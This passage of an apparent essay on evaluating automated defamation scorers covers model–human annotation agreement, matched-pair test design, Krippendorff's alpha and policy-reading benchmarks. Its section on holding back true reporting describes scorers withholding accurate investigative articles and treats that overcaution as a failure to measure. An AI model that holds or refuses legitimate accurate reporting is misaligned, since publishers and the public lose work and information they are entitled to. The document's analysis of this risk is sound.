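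R has its own difficulties because it is a prediction about people. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes that depended on the ordinary meaning of a word, and phrased each question in nine ways. Slight changes, such as "no or yes" in place of "yes or no", could reverse a model's conclusion. The models' answers were at most moderately correlated with those of 1,338 people. The models are old, but the test is easy to copy. A scorer can ask whether the notice suggests that Doran took the money, then whether it leaves her looking innocent, and hold the draft if the answers conflict.

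*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of predicting how human annotators would divide over hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers. One asks the model what proportion would choose a label, and the other asks for the most likely label ten times and counts the answers. On texts that had split the annotators, asking for the proportion came closer to the human split in 98% of comparisons. Models trained to reason on problems with a single right answer did worse on those texts than their ordinary counterparts in most comparisons. A scorer could therefore ask, "Out of 100 readers, how many would conclude that Doran stole the money?" and check the answer against a human sample.

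### Testing the scorer

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a test for "private person defamation" whose questions assume a lawsuit that never happened. The models almost always rejected the assumption, except in a language with little training data. A model could pass this test and still write the notice about Doran, which contains no false statement to reject.

Matched pairs are a better test for implied accusations. Each pair consists of two drafts that differ in one respect:

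| What differs | Damaging version | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Doran becomes treasurer, then the club finds the money missing | The club finds the money missing, then Doran becomes treasurer |
| One omitted fact | The notice without the audit | The notice with the audit |
| Identity | Two women named Dana Hale appear to be one person | The draft gives their different employers |
| Support in the sources | "Hale stole $40,000", and the sources name a hacker | The same sentence, and the sources contain her conviction |

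The scorer should get credit for a pair only if it flags the damaging version and passes the harmless one. Flagging at random half the time would succeed on a quarter of the pairs, while flagging everything or nothing would succeed on none. With 100 pairs and 80 successes, the true rate could be from about 71% to 87%, so small differences between scorers mean little.

The pairs need some variety to prevent shortcuts. If the harmless version is always longer, a program could learn to judge by length, so the damaging version should sometimes include an irrelevant sentence. In some pairs the added fact should make the text more damaging, for example an audit that dates the loss to April. Otherwise a scorer could pass by lowering the score whenever the word "audit" appears.

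Several people should label each draft, and the developers should report how far they agreed. The percentage of drafts they agree on is misleading when defamatory drafts are rare. If two annotators each labelled a random 5% of drafts as defamatory, they would disagree on only 9.5% of them. Two real annotators who disagree on 8% agree 92% of the time, but that is little better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by dividing the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected from chance and subtracting the result from 1. Here it is 1 − 8/9.5, or about 0.16, where 1 means perfect agreement.

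Disagreement between models can help identify texts that people would also disagree about. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 models, 165 online workers and three doctoral students classified texts from 14 political science studies, using the same instructions. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and models tended to disagree on the same texts as people did. Clearer instructions increased agreement. The three students were the researchers themselves, and "does this text imply a crime?" may divide people in other ways than a question about political topics. Still, the finding supports having a scorer ask several models and send the drafts they disagree on to a person.

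Agreement between models doesn't prove that readers would agree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that models agree with one another more than people do on contested subjects such as hate speech, and so can hide real differences of opinion. A test that keeps only the drafts on which all annotators agree can also hide how models handle disputed ones. Ruiz (2026), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, found that larger models tended to do best on social media posts that people agreed about, but often did worse than medium-sized ones on posts that people disagreed about. For the notice about Doran, the test data should record that 70 of 100 readers inferred theft, not just "yes".

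*Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that different pools of annotators disagree considerably about individual items, even when the overall rankings look stable. The publisher of a trade newsletter should therefore recruit some annotators from the trade.

### The risk of holding back true reporting

An accurate article revealing that a treasurer stole from a charity conveys a grave accusation that almost every reader will understand, so R and G are both high and only U distinguishes it from defamation. If the newspaper has the bank records and gives them to the scorer, the score might be 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.04. If the scorer finds no evidence either way and sets U at 0.5, the score is 0.43 and the article is held. An important story is most likely to lack published support when a newspaper is the first to report it, so a scorer could protect the people whose conduct most needs exposure.

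Models' reading errors can add to the problem. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that includes defamation among its ten subjects, gives models a conversation and a written policy and asks which rules the conversation breaks. GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, but in only 35.3% when the policy also contained exceptions and conditions. This is a strict measure, because a typical conversation broke five or six rules. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or denied it. Models also applied exceptions that didn't fit. A publisher that writes "flag accusations of crime, except in accurate court reports" can expect both kinds of mistake.

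Asking a model about one rule at a time may improve its judgements. The average score of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a guard model, rose from 23.6% to 52.4% on a benchmark's main measure when it judged each rule separately. GPT-5.5 improved by only about one point.

The best answer to the objection is that generated text is rarely original reporting. A chatbot has no confidential informants, and if it accuses someone of theft without a document to support the claim, it has probably misread something or made the claim up. Requiring a source in that case deprives the public of little useful information. A newsroom that uses the same scorer on its reporters' work needs a way for an editor to confirm that evidence exists without uploading it.

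The formula can also account for the value of reporting. If holding a story of public interest is five times as harmful as an ordinary hold, and a miss is nine times as harmful, the threshold rises from 0.10 to 5/(5 + 9), or about 0.36. The article with no available documents, at 0.43, would still exceed it, but many weaker allegations would not. The danger is that anyone who wants to publish an accusation can claim that it is in the public interest.

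A hold merely delays publication when someone is available to review the draft, as at a newspaper with a lawyer on call. For a small website with no editor, or an agent that discards a draft after an hour, a hold has the same effect as a refusal. Such publishers should set a time limit on holds and record how many held drafts are never published.

As a control, the test set should include accurate critical reporting, such as court reports, audits, and investigations with their documents attached. Developers should report the share of these items that the scorer holds back, as a separate figure from its overall false-alarm rate. If a scorer passes 9,000 weather and sports items but holds back 80 of 100 accurate reports about fraud, its overall false-alarm rate is below 1%, yet it would be useless to a newspaper that investigates fraud.
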